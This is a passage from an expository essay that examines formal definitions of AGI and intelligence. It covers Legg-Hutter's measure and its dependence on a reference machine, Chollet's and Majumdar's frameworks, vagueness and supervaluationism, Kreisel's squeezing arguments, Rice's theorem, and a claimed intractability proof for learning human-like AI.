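The proof fails if the pass mark is even slightly below the highest score, because a machine could then pass in principle. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a version of the formula that discounts later rewards, and proves that ordinary programs can come as close to the highest score as anyone likes. A program could store AIXI's opening moves in a table and play them in order. If the table is long enough, whatever the program does afterwards hardly affects the score. Nobody knows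 how to fill in such a table, and it would be absurdly large, but it is finite, so some program contains it.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program for a task depends on the programming language. One language might have a single command for sorting a list, while another needs twenty lines. In the same way, K depends on a reference machine, the universal Turing machine that runs the programs.

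Suppose environment A's shortest description is 3 bits long on one reference machine and 6 bits on another, while environment B's is 6 bits on the first machine and 3 on the second. One agent earns the full reward of 1 in A and nothing in any other environment, and a second agent earns 1 in B and nothing in any other.

| Agent | Score on machine 1 | Score on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds only in A | 1/8 | 1/64 |
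| Succeeds only in B | 1/64 | 1/8 |

The agent that succeeds in A is eight times as intelligent as the other on machine 1 and one eighth as intelligent on machine 2, although neither agent's behavior changes between the columns.

A theorem limits how much K can change. Any universal machine can run another's programs with a translator, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to any description. A 100-bit translator hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a billion-bit string. But K is an exponent in the formula for Υ, so the same 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

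Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that a change of reference machine could change which of two agents is more intelligent. They expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents as long as the machines were simple. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter investigated what could happen without that restriction. They considered all universal priors, which are weightings that give every computable environment at least some weight, and proved the following:

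- For any such weighting, there is another that makes AIXI stupid. An AIXI that uses the second weighting can score as close as one likes to the lowest possible score under the first.
- For any AIXI, there is a weighting under which it scores almost 0 while some other agent scores almost 1.
- For any program at all, including one that does nothing, there is a weighting under which its score is almost the highest possible.

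To prove that AIXI can score near zero, suppose its first move is "left" and there is an environment in which an agent that starts with "left" earns nothing forever, while an agent that starts with anything else earns the maximum forever. If this environment gets 99 per cent of the weight and the remaining 1 per cent is divided among all environments in their old proportions, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts by going right scores at least 0.99.

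"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" describes an environment that makes an idle program look brilliant by threatening any agent that acts differently. Everything seems normal as long as the agent does what the idle program would do, but if it ever does anything else, it earns nothing from then on. When this environment has enough weight, even AIXI obeys the threat unless it already expects almost no reward from obeying. It never learns whether the threat is real, because testing it would be too risky. This is why a bad reference machine can do more harm to an agent than to a program that only predicts sequences. The predictor makes some extra mistakes and learns from them, but the agent may never take the action that would reveal its mistake.

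### Can a better choice of machine rescue the formula?

These results don't show that the ranking of agents varies greatly between reference machines that anyone would choose. Leike and Hutter call their own machines unnatural, and the obvious reply is to allow only natural ones, but there is no agreed definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to find one by looking at how easily universal machines can simulate each other. He hoped this would pick out a best weighting of the machines, but no such weighting exists.

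Another idea is to require a short translator between the chosen machine and some standard one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, points out that someone would then have to choose the standard machine. The requirement also might not exclude the rigged machines. By the bounds in the 2015 paper, a machine that makes AIXI follow a favoured program as long as it expects at least a thousandth of the maximum reward needs only about ten extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The translator in the other direction is longer, but it can still be fairly short if the favoured program is as simple as "do nothing".

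A test designer can reduce the problem by choosing questions carefully. In José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, people or programs continue sequences such as a, d, g, j, where the answer is m. The test includes only questions with one answer that is much simpler than the alternatives, so a modest change of machine is unlikely to change the answer. But it leaves out every problem in which the agent has to act, and somebody still chooses which problems to include.

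One could also replace Υ with a standard that doesn't depend on the reference machine. If an agent does enough extra exploring, its average performance approaches the best available in every computable environment, whichever machine it started with. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard, because "the best available" depends on where the agent has ended up. An agent that jumped into a deep well could still meet the standard by doing as well as possible at the bottom.

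### Chollet's measure of learning

Legg and Hutter judge an agent only by how well it performs, so they accept that a gigantic table of ready-made answers would be intelligent if it did well in enough environments. François Chollet, whose ideas led to the ARC puzzles, disagrees. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks by giving it enough knowledge or practice, even if it can hardly cope with anything new. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a stated range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how hard it was to generalise from that experience.

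By this standard, a spider that spins an elaborate web by instinct has a skill but shows little intelligence. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) describes the measure as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure the system needed.

Suppose two programs learn a card game to the same standard, the first after 20 practice games and the second after 60. If they started with the same knowledge, the first is more intelligent. But suppose its developers had given it 100 units of knowledge about cards, and the second program had only 10. If a practice game counts as one unit, the first program used 120 units in total and the second used 70, so the second was more efficient. If a game counts as five units, the totals are 200 and 310, and the first was more efficient.

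Chollet uses algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that includes Kolmogorov complexity, to measure knowledge and experience on a common scale. This is better than inventing a conversion between them for each game, but the results again depend on the choice of reference machine, because the length of a shortest program does. The 2022 paper adds that other people could quantify the same terms differently.

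Somebody also has to choose the range of tasks, the weight of each task and the level of skill the system must reach. A program that learns visual puzzles from three examples but needs a billion sentences to learn a language is highly intelligent over one range of tasks but not over another. Chollet's definition explicitly ties intelligence to a scope of tasks, and he considers even human intelligence general only in a limited sense.

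His measure may also leave out part of what people mean by "intelligence". *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning shows intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. An elderly judge might take months to learn a new computer system and still understand a difficult case better than any colleague.

### Making the parameters part of the definition

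*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, January 2026) keeps the parameters. It treats AGI as a relation between an agent and four other things, written AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B). A is the agent, T is a family of tasks, μ is the task distribution, Π is the way of scoring performance, and B is a budget of computing, memory, practice, time and tools. In Υ, μ stands for a single environment instead.

The agent must meet nine conditions. One is breadth, which requires it to reach a pass mark on a randomly chosen task with at least a set probability, such as a score of 80 on 95 per cent of tasks. The agent must also adapt to a task with limited practice, do better on new tasks after experience with others, combine its skills, cope with small changes to a task and pursue goals. Finally, it must gain from using tools, judge its own chances of success accurately and stay within set constraints.

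An agent must meet all nine conditions to count as AGI, and one of them is that its average score must rise by some fixed amount when it gets tools. A machine that scores 100 per cent on everything without tools can't improve, so it isn't AGI under this definition. The definition is therefore not a more precise version of what people mean by "AGI", because a machine that does every task perfectly without help ought to be one of the clearest cases.

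Majumdar's first theorem is that the same agent can be AGI under one task distribution and not under another. To prove it, he takes one task that the agent does well and one that it does badly. He first puts all the probability on the good task, then puts it all on the bad one, and sets the pass marks between the two scores. (He doesn't separately check the conditions that compare two versions of the agent, such as the one about tools.)

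The conclusion is true, but it follows almost entirely from writing μ into the definition. One could prove in the same way that whether a student passes an exam depends on the questions. The distributions in the proof also contain only one task each, so a chess program would have "breadth" if chess were the only task, which is far from what people mean when they call a machine general. A more informative result would be two distributions that both represent human abilities reasonably well but lead to different verdicts. That can happen, as it did when different weights let either Birch or Cedar pass, but showing it requires an argument about which weights are reasonable.

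He also claims that no definition of AGI can be independent of the distribution of tasks. He proves that, for a finite list of tasks, the lowest average an agent can get under any distribution equals its score on its worst task. Suppose it scores 90, 80 and 70 on three tasks. Its average can't be below 70 under any distribution, and is exactly 70 when only the worst task counts. But then "scores at least 70 on every task" is a definition that doesn't need a distribution, much like Hendrycks and colleagues' requirement of a full score on all ten abilities. Majumdar objects that anyone could spoil such a result by adding one very hard task to the list. That is a good reason to choose the list carefully, but once the list is fixed, the test has a definite result without any weights.

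### How small a shift is enough?

Majumdar claims that "arbitrarily small" changes to the task distribution can stop an agent from being AGI. Suppose an agent must pass 95 per cent of tasks to have breadth, and it passes 98 per cent. Majumdar replaces a slice of the distribution with a task that the agent fails. If the slice is more than 5 per cent of the distribution, the agent fails more than 5 per cent of the time and no longer has breadth.

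So the theorem covers only shifts larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. Much smaller shifts may do no harm. Moving 1 per cent of the probability can raise this agent's failure rate from 2 to at most 3 per cent, and it still passes. An arbitrarily small shift can make the agent fail only if it was already exactly at the limit. Similarly, a man who only just counts as tall under an exact cutoff would not count if he were slightly shorter, but this doesn't mean that tall men don't exist.

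His theorem about robustness contains a mistake. The condition allows a change in the tasks to harm the agent's performance on up to a certain share of them, say 5 per cent. He then argues that the agent fails the condition if the change harms it on any share above zero, which would be correct only if the allowance were zero. Another theorem, about transfer, uses a standard bound on the gap between an agent's average score on its training tasks and its expected score on new ones. The bound limits only that gap, so it doesn't limit how well the agent can do.

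Apart from an undecidability result that relies on Rice's theorem, the correct parts of these theorems mostly restate the definition. Majumdar concludes that claims about AGI are undefined unless they specify the parameters, and that forecasts of when it will arrive are "category errors". "Underspecified" would be more accurate, because someone who hears that AGI will arrive in 2030 can ask which tasks the forecaster means. Some claims can be judged without specifying the tasks, because the answer would be the same for any sensible choice. For example, a pocket calculator isn't AGI under any task distribution that represents the breadth of human ability.

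### Dropping the word "general"

In February 2026, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, proposed giving up on "general" in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that people seem general to themselves only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history, plays badly compared with programs that are not especially hard to write. Some animals can find their way by echoes far better than people can.

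Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already objected to this argument, and Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis said it rests on a confusion between general and universal intelligence, and that a brain can in principle learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have little time, memory or data, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

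Hassabis and his critics seem to disagree mainly about the budget, the B in Majumdar's definition. Turing's analysis implies that a person with unlimited time and paper could carry out any computer program by hand. Hassabis therefore has a strong case if the budget is unlimited, and his critics have one if it is limited to a human lifetime.

They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence in place of AGI. A system has this intelligence if it can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They measure progress by how quickly the system learns new skills.

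One argument for the change is that a truly general machine is not feasible. Goldfeder and colleagues appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which they say rules out Legg and Hutter's definition, among others. But the formula for Υ doesn't weight all environments equally, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, as Legg and Hutter pointed out in 2007 when others raised the same objection. A second argument is that finite energy, spread over infinitely many tasks, leaves almost nothing for each. This assumes that every task needs its own share, but a short program can add infinitely many pairs of numbers without being trained separately for each pair.

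Their case for specialised machines is stronger. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins very well because its developers built it for that one purpose, and a machine of the same size that also had to fold laundry would probably be worse at proteins. This is a reason to build specialised machines, but it doesn't show that breadth is meaningless. Their own definition requires a lot of breadth, since the system must be able to learn every task people can do.

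The new term is not obviously clearer than the old one either. It doesn't specify which people the system must exceed. Taken literally, it is also impossible to satisfy, because many people already play noughts and crosses perfectly and no machine can do better. Presumably the system is meant to at least match people, or do the task faster. The paper also acknowledges that it doesn't define which tasks are useful, and mentions economic value and social agreement as possible answers. Somebody would still have to decide how to combine a system's learning speeds on different tasks, as with scores on the ten abilities.

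### Where the vagueness went

The formulas remove one kind of vagueness. Once someone chooses a reference machine, every agent has exactly one value of Υ, even if nobody can calculate it. Likewise, once someone chooses the tasks, weights, budget and pass marks, an agent either meets Majumdar's conditions or doesn't. But people who disagreed about whether a machine was AGI can disagree about these choices for much the same reasons.

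Moving the disagreement to the parameters can still be useful, because some comparisons have the same result whatever the parameters are. An agent that succeeds in both environment A and environment B scores 9/64 on either of the two reference machines, which is more than either specialist scores. If A and B were the only environments, this agent would be the most intelligent of the three whichever machine was chosen.

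This stops working when the formula covers every computable environment. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does at least as well as another in all of them and better in at least one. For one agent to be better in this sense, the two must act differently in some situation. But one can then construct an environment that leads both agents to that situation, then gives the supposedly worse one the maximum reward forever and the other none. So across all computable environments, any judgement that one agent is more intelligent than another depends on the weights.

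Comparisons that don't depend on the weights become possible again if the environments are limited, for example to things that people do. Someone then has to decide which tasks to include, but what people ordinarily mean by AGI can help with that decision. People who talk about AGI plainly care more about conversation than about navigating by echoes, but they have no opinion about universal Turing machines. A list of human tasks with debatable weights may therefore be closer to what they mean than a formula that covers everything a computer can simulate.

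## When can a vague requirement support a negative theorem?

No tall man can stand upright in a box one metre high. We can be sure of this without deciding whether "tall" starts at 185 cm or 186 cm, so a vague word doesn't always prevent a proof of impossibility. A proof can get from a vague word to an exact conclusion in several ways, some of which suit "AGI" better than others.

### A condition that every sharpening shares

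The argument about the box works because every sharpening of "tall" requires a man to be more than a metre in height. In general, if every sharpening of a term implies the same exact condition N, then a proof that nothing can meet N also proves that nothing falls under the term, whichever sharpening we choose. This holds whatever vagueness is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness describes epistemicists, who think that a vague word has an exact cutoff that nobody can discover. If they are right, the cutoff for "tall" is still above one metre.

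A perfectly accurate flat map of the Earth is a less obvious case. People may disagree about how much detail such a map needs, but it must at least show all distances in the right proportion, and no flat map can do that. Suppose the Earth is a sphere 40,000 km around, and A and C are points on opposite sides of the equator, 20,000 km apart along the surface. The North Pole is 10,000 km from each of them, and so is B, a point on the equator halfway between them. On flat paper, the only spot 10,000 km from both A and C at the map's scale is the midpoint of the line between them. The mapmaker would therefore have to put the North Pole and B on the same spot, although they are 10,000 km apart.

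This proof depends on the word "perfectly". Hikers call a map accurate if it gets them home, and a map with tiny errors in its distances can do that. Perfect distances aren't necessary for a map to be accurate in this sense, so the proof doesn't show that the maps hikers want are impossible.

It is hard to find a condition that is both clearly necessary for AGI and provably impossible to meet, though it is easy to find one that is either. For example, an AGI must be able to do more than arithmetic, but many machines already can. Majumdar considers the popular idea that an AGI could solve any problem. If the problems include predicting whether an arbitrary program will halt, the halting argument proves that no program can solve them all. But no ordinary adult is known to have this ability either, so a machine with roughly human breadth doesn't need it. If we leave such problems out, the proof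 no longer applies, and whether the goal is impossible depends on which problems remain.

### What happened to "fair"

People can also accept a theorem and still reject one of its conditions. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a result that people often summarise as "no voting system is fair". Since "fair" is vague, he replaced it with exact conditions on rules that turn voters' rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group:

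- The rule must work whatever rankings the voters submit.
- If every voter prefers A to B, the group must rank A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B must depend only on how voters rank those two, not on where they put C.
- No single voter may dictate the group's ranking.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions. Critics most often reject the condition about C. To see why, suppose voters give two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. Three voters rank the options A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. B wins with seven points to A's six. If the two voters then change their ranking to B, A, C, A wins with eight points to seven. The group's ranking of A and B has reversed, although no voter has changed which of the two they prefer.

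This looks unfair if only the comparison between A and B should matter. Defenders of the points system reply that the two voters first ranked A last and then ranked it second, which is some evidence of how strongly they preferred B to A, and that a fair rule may use it. Others drop the requirement that the rule work for every set of rankings. For example, if the options are tax rates and each voter likes a rate less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting gives a consistent ranking whenever the number of voters is odd.

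These replies block the step from Arrow's theorem to the claim that no voting system is fair, without refuting the theorem itself. That step requires all of Arrow's conditions to be necessary for fairness, so a critic has to reject only one. The same goes for a definition of AGI with many conditions, such as Majumdar's nine. If no system could meet all nine, people who wanted to build AGI could drop the least plausible one.

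### Truth on every sharpening

We can also prove a vague requirement impossible by showing, one at a time, that each precise meaning it could have is impossible. Suppose a teacher wants to divide 17 pupils into a few equal teams, where "a few" might mean up to four, five or six. If we check each number separately, we find that dividing 17 by two, three, four, five or six always leaves a remainder, so the teacher can't do it whichever of these meanings we choose.

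The philosopher Kit Fine's theory of vagueness, known as supervaluationism, explains why this is enough to make the vague claim itself false. *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) treats a vague sentence as true if it is true under every way of making it completely precise, false if it is false under every such way, and neither otherwise.

He was dissatisfied with the simpler idea of giving borderline sentences a third value, "indefinite", and calculating the value of a longer sentence from its parts. His example is a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "The blob is red" are both indefinite, but "The blob is pink and red" is false, because the two colours exclude each other. If the blob is also on the border of being small, "The blob is pink and small" also combines two indefinite sentences, but it is indefinite rather than false. The values of the parts therefore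 can't determine the value of the whole. Sharpenings explain the difference, since some of them make the blob both pink and small but none makes it both pink and red.

The same approach allows some definite claims about borderline AGIs. Of the six abilities in the earlier table, Alder had five and Cedar three. As long as the only open question is how many abilities an AGI needs, "If Cedar is AGI, so is Alder" is true on every sharpening, even if neither machine is clearly AGI. It is no longer true on all of them if we also allow sharpenings that make learning from a few demonstrations essential, because Cedar can do that and Alder can't.

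The main objection to supervaluationism is that it can count a claim that something exists as true when no particular instance of the claim is true. Imagine that a company improves a machine slightly every week for ten years, starting with a calculator and ending with something that can do everything people do. On each sharpening, there is a first week in which the machine counts as AGI. Fine's theory therefore makes it true that AGI arrived in some particular week. But it isn't true of any given week that AGI arrived then, because the first week differs from one sharpening to the next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, supervaluationists add, when pressed, that they don't mean there really is a sharp threshold, but this sounds like taking back the claim that AGI arrived in a particular week.

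Fine defends his view with a comparison to ambiguity. Suppose John has gone to the river bank to fish. "John went to the bank, or he did not go to the bank" is true whichever kind of bank we mean, as long as we mean the same kind both times. But "John went to the bank" is false if we mean a financial bank, and "John did not go to the bank" is false if we mean a river bank. So an "or" sentence can be true on both meanings when neither half is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, critics reply that logicians normally ask which bank someone means before applying logic.

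Whoever is right, the objection does little to weaken negative theorems. If "No machine is AGI" were true on every sharpening, then for each machine, "This machine is not AGI" would also be true on every sharpening. The claim doesn't depend on an example that changes from one sharpening to another.

Under supervaluationism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, showing that a statement isn't true doesn't show that it is false. Fine argues that ordinary logic still holds for vague sentences, but that a rule of reasoning fails once the word "definitely" is introduced. Showing that no machine is definitely AGI doesn't show that no machine is AGI, since some could be borderline cases. To prove AGI impossible, one has to show that "some machine could be AGI" is false on every sharpening.

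It may also be unclear which sharpenings are admissible. Fine accepts that there can be borderline cases of borderline cases, such as a man with slightly fewer hairs than a friend who is borderline bald. A proof of a negative theorem can include the doubtful sharpenings to make sure it covers all the admissible ones, but this makes the proof harder. If one admissible sharpening of "AGI" is so lenient that an existing machine meets it, "AGI is impossible" can't be true on all of them.

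### Squeezing an informal idea between two exact ones

Georg Kreisel thought that people give up on informal ideas too easily. He observed that a first look at a traditional philosophical notion almost always turns up ambiguities, and that the shock leads people to expect an endless chain of them (Dean and Kurokawa, 2021, *On the methodology of informal rigour*). In his experience, a few distinctions were often enough to get a decisive result. He called his method "informal rigour" and compared it to philosophical proof.

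His best-known example is about valid arguments. The argument "Every logician is patient. Ada is a logician. So Ada is patient" is valid because of its form. The conclusion is true whenever the premises are, however we reinterpret "logician", "patient" and "Ada". This idea of validity is exact enough to teach to beginners, but it is still rather vague because it doesn't specify what the words may be reinterpreted to mean. For example, mathematicians study very large infinite collections, and people may disagree about whether counterexamples drawn from them should count.

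*Squeezing arguments* (Smith, 2010) sets out Kreisel's solution for arguments written in first-order logic, the formal language of the Entscheidungsproblem. Kreisel looked for two precisely defined classes of arguments, one containing only arguments that are certainly valid and another that certainly includes every valid argument.

The first class contains the arguments provable in a standard system of rules. Each rule obviously leads from truths only to truths, so any chain of these rules does too. Every argument in this class is therefore valid in the informal sense.

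The second class contains the arguments that have no counterexample among the whole numbers. Consider "Some logicians are patient. Ada is a logician. So Ada is patient." Let "logician" mean an even number, let "patient" mean greater than 10, and let "Ada" be the number 2. Some even numbers are greater than 10, and 2 is even, but 2 is not greater than 10. Any counterexample of this kind shows that an argument is invalid, whatever anyone thinks about larger collections, so every valid argument belongs to the second class.

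The informal idea now lies between two exact ones. The usual proof that the rules are complete also shows that any argument with no counterexample among the whole numbers has a proof in the system. The first class therefore contains everything in the second. Since the valid arguments include everything in the first class and nothing outside the second, all three classes must be the same.

This lets us extend a negative theorem to the informal idea of validity. Turing and Church had shown that no Turing machine can decide which formulas are provable. Since the provable arguments are exactly those that are valid because of their form, no Turing machine can decide which arguments are valid in this sense either.

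Smith warns against concluding too much from Kreisel's argument. The philosopher Hartry Field had described it as being about our intuitive notion of validity, but Smith doubts that any single such notion exists. Given what water is, the premise of "The cup contains some water, so it contains some H₂O molecules" can't be true while the conclusion is false, yet people may disagree about whether the argument is valid. They also disagree about arguments from contradictory premises, which standard logic counts as valid whatever the conclusion is. Someone has to decide these cases before Kreisel's squeezing argument can begin. But once they have settled on validity because of form, with the usual meanings of "and", "not" and "all", the remaining vagueness makes no difference to which arguments count as valid.

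Others are more doubtful. *Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal notions* argues that such arguments fail to capture a single informal notion of validity. In *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Chow (2016) objects that the step from the exact classes to the informal idea isn't mathematics, because someone has to affirm that the informal idea lies between them and no theorem can prove that it does. That is true, but both bounds in Kreisel's example are very hard to deny.

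Such bounds are harder to find for computability. In *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (2010), Smith notes that "can be computed" might refer to people or to machines, and might or might not take practical limits into account. If we take it to mean step-by-step calculation by rule, without practical limits, then every recursive function is obviously computable. It is harder to find an exact condition that every calculation must meet. Smith thinks Turing's tape is too restrictive for this, because people who calculate on paper insert new pages and throw old ones away, but he believes a more relaxed condition would work.

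A squeeze fails when a term's upper and lower bounds don't meet. Smith points out that "tall" lies between "over seven foot" and "over five foot", but many men are over five foot and not over seven. "AGI" is in the same position. A machine that equals the best human expert at everything certainly has human breadth, and a machine that can do only arithmetic certainly doesn't. Current language models lie between these bounds, so no theorem can show that the gap is empty.

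### One proof for every behavioural definition

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, can cover a huge number of precise versions of a vague requirement at once. It applies to behavioural properties, which depend only on what a program outputs for each input, not on how it is written. "Gives the correct sum of any two whole numbers" is a behavioural property, while "has fewer than 1,000 lines" is not. Rice proved that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

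The proof relies on the halting argument, and we can give it directly for AGI. Suppose AGI is a behavioural property and at least one program, G, has it. A program that runs forever without output lacks it. Now take any machine M and any input for M, and write a program Q that first runs M on that input and discards the result. If M stops, Q then does whatever G would do.

If M halts, Q gives the same outputs as G, so Q is AGI. If M runs forever, Q never reaches the second stage and outputs nothing, so Q is not AGI. An algorithm that could always determine whether a program is AGI could therefore determine whether M halts. Since M could be any machine, the algorithm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

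This argument works without a definition of AGI. People can choose any list of tasks, any weights and any pass mark, as long as the result depends only on behaviour, some program passes, and a program that does nothing fails. But it doesn't cover every way of making the term precise. Hendrycks and colleagues give a tenth of their score for speed, and Chollet's measure depends on how much knowledge and experience a system needed to acquire its skills. Two programs can give the same outputs but differ in both respects.

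Majumdar uses Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can certify that a system is an AGI, even if the algorithm is part of an AGI examining itself. Apart from a difficulty about budgets, this is a good example of a negative theorem that doesn't depend on defining a vague term precisely, though it concerns testing for AGI rather than building it.

The proof can't show that AGI is impossible, because it begins by assuming that some program is AGI. If no program were, a test that always answered "no" would never be wrong. The same theorem implies that no algorithm can pick out, from all possible programs, those that add correctly, yet pocket calculators do add correctly.

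The theorem rules out only a single method that works for every program. People may still be able to find out whether one particular system is AGI, just as a programmer can prove that one addition program is correct by going through it line by line.

Majumdar overlooks this when he concludes that plans for an AI to improve itself are "ill-posed" if they require it to certify that each new version is AGI. Such an AI would only have to check the versions it was considering, not all possible programs. It could reject any version it couldn't verify. It might reject some good ones this way, but it would never need the universal test that the theorem rules out.

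He also claims that no sound formal theory can contain a formula that is provable for exactly those agents that are AGI. He argues that one could turn such a theory into a test by searching simultaneously for a proof that an agent is AGI and a proof that it isn't. But if the agent isn't AGI, the theory may contain no proof either way, and the search would never end. This happens with halting. Whenever a machine halts, one can prove it in ordinary arithmetic by writing out the machine's steps, but this doesn't provide a test, because for some machines that run forever there is no proof that they do.

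### Does the argument survive a budget?

Majumdar's definition limits the computing, memory and time an agent may use, and the proof fails under these limits. Suppose the budget allows a million steps per task, and M takes a trillion steps to halt. Q would use up its budget before it began to behave like G, so it would not be AGI even though M halts. A test for AGI would then not reveal whether M halts.

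He states that Rice's theorem applies directly to agents that respect a budget, and treats an agent that exceeds its budget as if it ran forever. But there is no general way to tell whether a program will run forever, while counting steps is enough to tell whether it has exceeded a million. Rice's theorem is about all programs, so it doesn't automatically hold for a smaller class whose members all stop on time.

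An evaluator can usually test Majumdar's condition of breadth. Suppose an agent must pass 95 per cent of 1,000 equally likely tasks, using at most a million steps on each. The evaluator can run the agent on every task and count the passes, which takes the agent at most a billion steps.

If there are infinitely many tasks, she can test enough of them to cover 99.9 per cent of the total probability. An agent that passes tasks worth 97 per cent has already met the condition, whatever it would do on the rest. If the result is too close to call, she can test more tasks. She might have to go on forever only if the agent's success rate is exactly 95 per cent. (All this assumes that she can calculate the score and the probability of each task.)

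Some of the other conditions might still be undecidable. For example, robustness has to hold for every permitted change to the tasks, and there could be infinitely many changes. But their undecidability would need a separate proof, which Majumdar doesn't give. Rice's theorem clearly applies only to behavioural definitions without a budget.

A random sample of tasks can provide good evidence even when running every task would take too long. If an agent failed more than 5 per cent of tasks, the chance that it would pass 200 randomly chosen ones in a row would be less than one in 28,000. Majumdar argues that no finite set of observations can reliably settle whether an agent is AGI under every possible task distribution. This is partly right, because an agent's failure rate can be arbitrarily close to the limit, so no fixed number of tests is enough for every agent. But this difficulty only concerns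 borderline agents, and 200 successes in a row would still be good evidence that an agent fails no more than 5 per cent of tasks.

### Why AGI has no Church-Turing thesis

Turing proved that his machines can't solve the Entscheidungsproblem, and the Church-Turing thesis extends this result to every method. A major reason for accepting the thesis is that independent attempts to define "computable" precisely led to the same class of functions. According to Dean and Kurokawa, Kreisel called the notion of a mechanical process stable for this reason.

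Formal definitions of intelligence conflict even in simple cases. For example, Legg and Hutter's measure can rate a gigantic table of ready-made answers as highly intelligent, while Chollet's does not.

Part of the explanation is that computability allows machines unlimited time and memory, so if a slow machine can simulate a fast one, the two can compute exactly the same functions. Differences between machines still matter when we measure intelligence. It matters whether a system needs ten examples or ten million, and in Legg and Hutter's formula a change of reference machine can reverse the ranking of two agents.

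If we ignored limits on time and storage here as well, the definitions might agree, but they would no longer be useful. Without those limits, an old laptop could run any program that any other computer can. Judged only by what it could do with the right program, it would be as general as the most advanced AI system.

The definitions could still converge. Kreisel's warning against despairing of a concept after the shock of finding it ambiguous applies to "intelligence" as it did to "validity". But Smith's examples suggest that people agree on a definition only after they have settled what they are trying to make exact. To study computability, logicians could agree to ignore how long a calculation takes. To define intelligence, people would have to agree on which abilities matter and how much, and those who want a machine for office work have little reason to weight abilities the same way as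 those who want one for scientific research.

By itself, a proof that nothing meets one formal definition of AGI applies only to that definition. To extend the result to AGI in general, someone has to show that the other reasonable definitions imply the condition the proof rules out.

### Two checks for a claimed proof

The first thing to check in any claimed proof that AGI is impossible is whether the condition it uses is necessary for AGI. A good test is to look for a machine that fails the condition but that most people would still call AGI. Majumdar's condition about tools, for example, rules out a machine that does every task perfectly without them. If the condition isn't necessary, the conclusion about AGI doesn't follow, even if the mathematics is correct.

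The second check is whether people would fail the condition too. Majumdar maintains that people don't satisfy any formal notion of generality, and mentions that they often fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for machines. He takes this as a reason not to define AGI by comparison with people. It is a better reason to reject any formal notion that people fail, at least for those who use "AGI" to mean a machine with roughly human breadth. A condition that people don't meet can't be necessary for having the breadth that people have. (It could still be necessary for superintelligence, which some people also call AGI.)

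If a proof shows that no machine can answer every question of some kind correctly, we should ask whether people can answer all of them correctly, not just most of them. If people are right nine times in ten, a machine that is also right nine times in ten has matched them, and the proof doesn't rule that out. For the comparison to be fair, people and machines should also have comparable time, information and tools.

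If people do meet the condition, then it can be met, so the proof has to rely on a difference between people and the machines it covers. The difference might be in how the machines work or how they are made, and the conclusion then applies only to machines of that kind. For instance, a theorem about machines that learn from examples would not rule out a machine built another way.

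## Has it been proved that human-like AI cannot be learned from data?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claimed to have formally proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They assume that human thinking is a form of computation, so they accept that some program could behave as people do. But they deny that anyone could find such a program by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

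A problem is intractable if a computer could solve it in principle but, under standard assumptions, would need resources that grow faster than any polynomial in the problem's size. Suppose a computer performs a billion steps a second and a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps. Size 30 takes about a second, size 60 takes 36 years, and size 90 takes about 39 billion years. If the problem took n² steps, size 90 would take less than a hundred-thousandth of a second.

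### Dr. Ingenia's task

The proof is about a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from records of what people do. Each record pairs a situation with a behaviour, both written as strings of 0s and 1s. A situation takes up to n bits. The records come from a distribution D, which describes how people may behave in different situations, and Dr. Ingenia can draw as many as she has time for.

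Her data have no errors and no bias, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She must produce a program A that fits in the K bits of memory she has for storing it.

For each situation s, let B_s be the set of behaviours that people might display, and let B be the set of all the behaviours that the code can express. Someone who picked a behaviour at random would get a human-like one with probability |B_s|/|B|, where the bars mean the number of members of a set. Dr. Ingenia's program has to do slightly better than that. When s is drawn from D, it must satisfy

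Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Her method only has to produce such a program with probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) may be small as long as they are "non-negligible", which means that for some fixed power d they are at least 1/nᵈ once n is large enough. For example, 1/n³ is non-negligible, but 1/2ⁿ is not.

Suppose the code can express a million behaviours and people might display 1,000 of them in any given situation. A random choice is then human-like 0.1 per cent of the time. A program that was human-like 0.2 per cent of the time would beat chance, and a method that produced such a program once in a hundred attempts would count as a success.

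Van Rooij and colleagues chose this weak requirement deliberately, because a proof that nobody can meet it also covers every stronger one. Any machine with roughly human breadth could surely act appropriately more often than one that acted at random, so the requirement is a plausible necessary condition for AGI under any precise definition of the term.

### Perfect programs and useless ones

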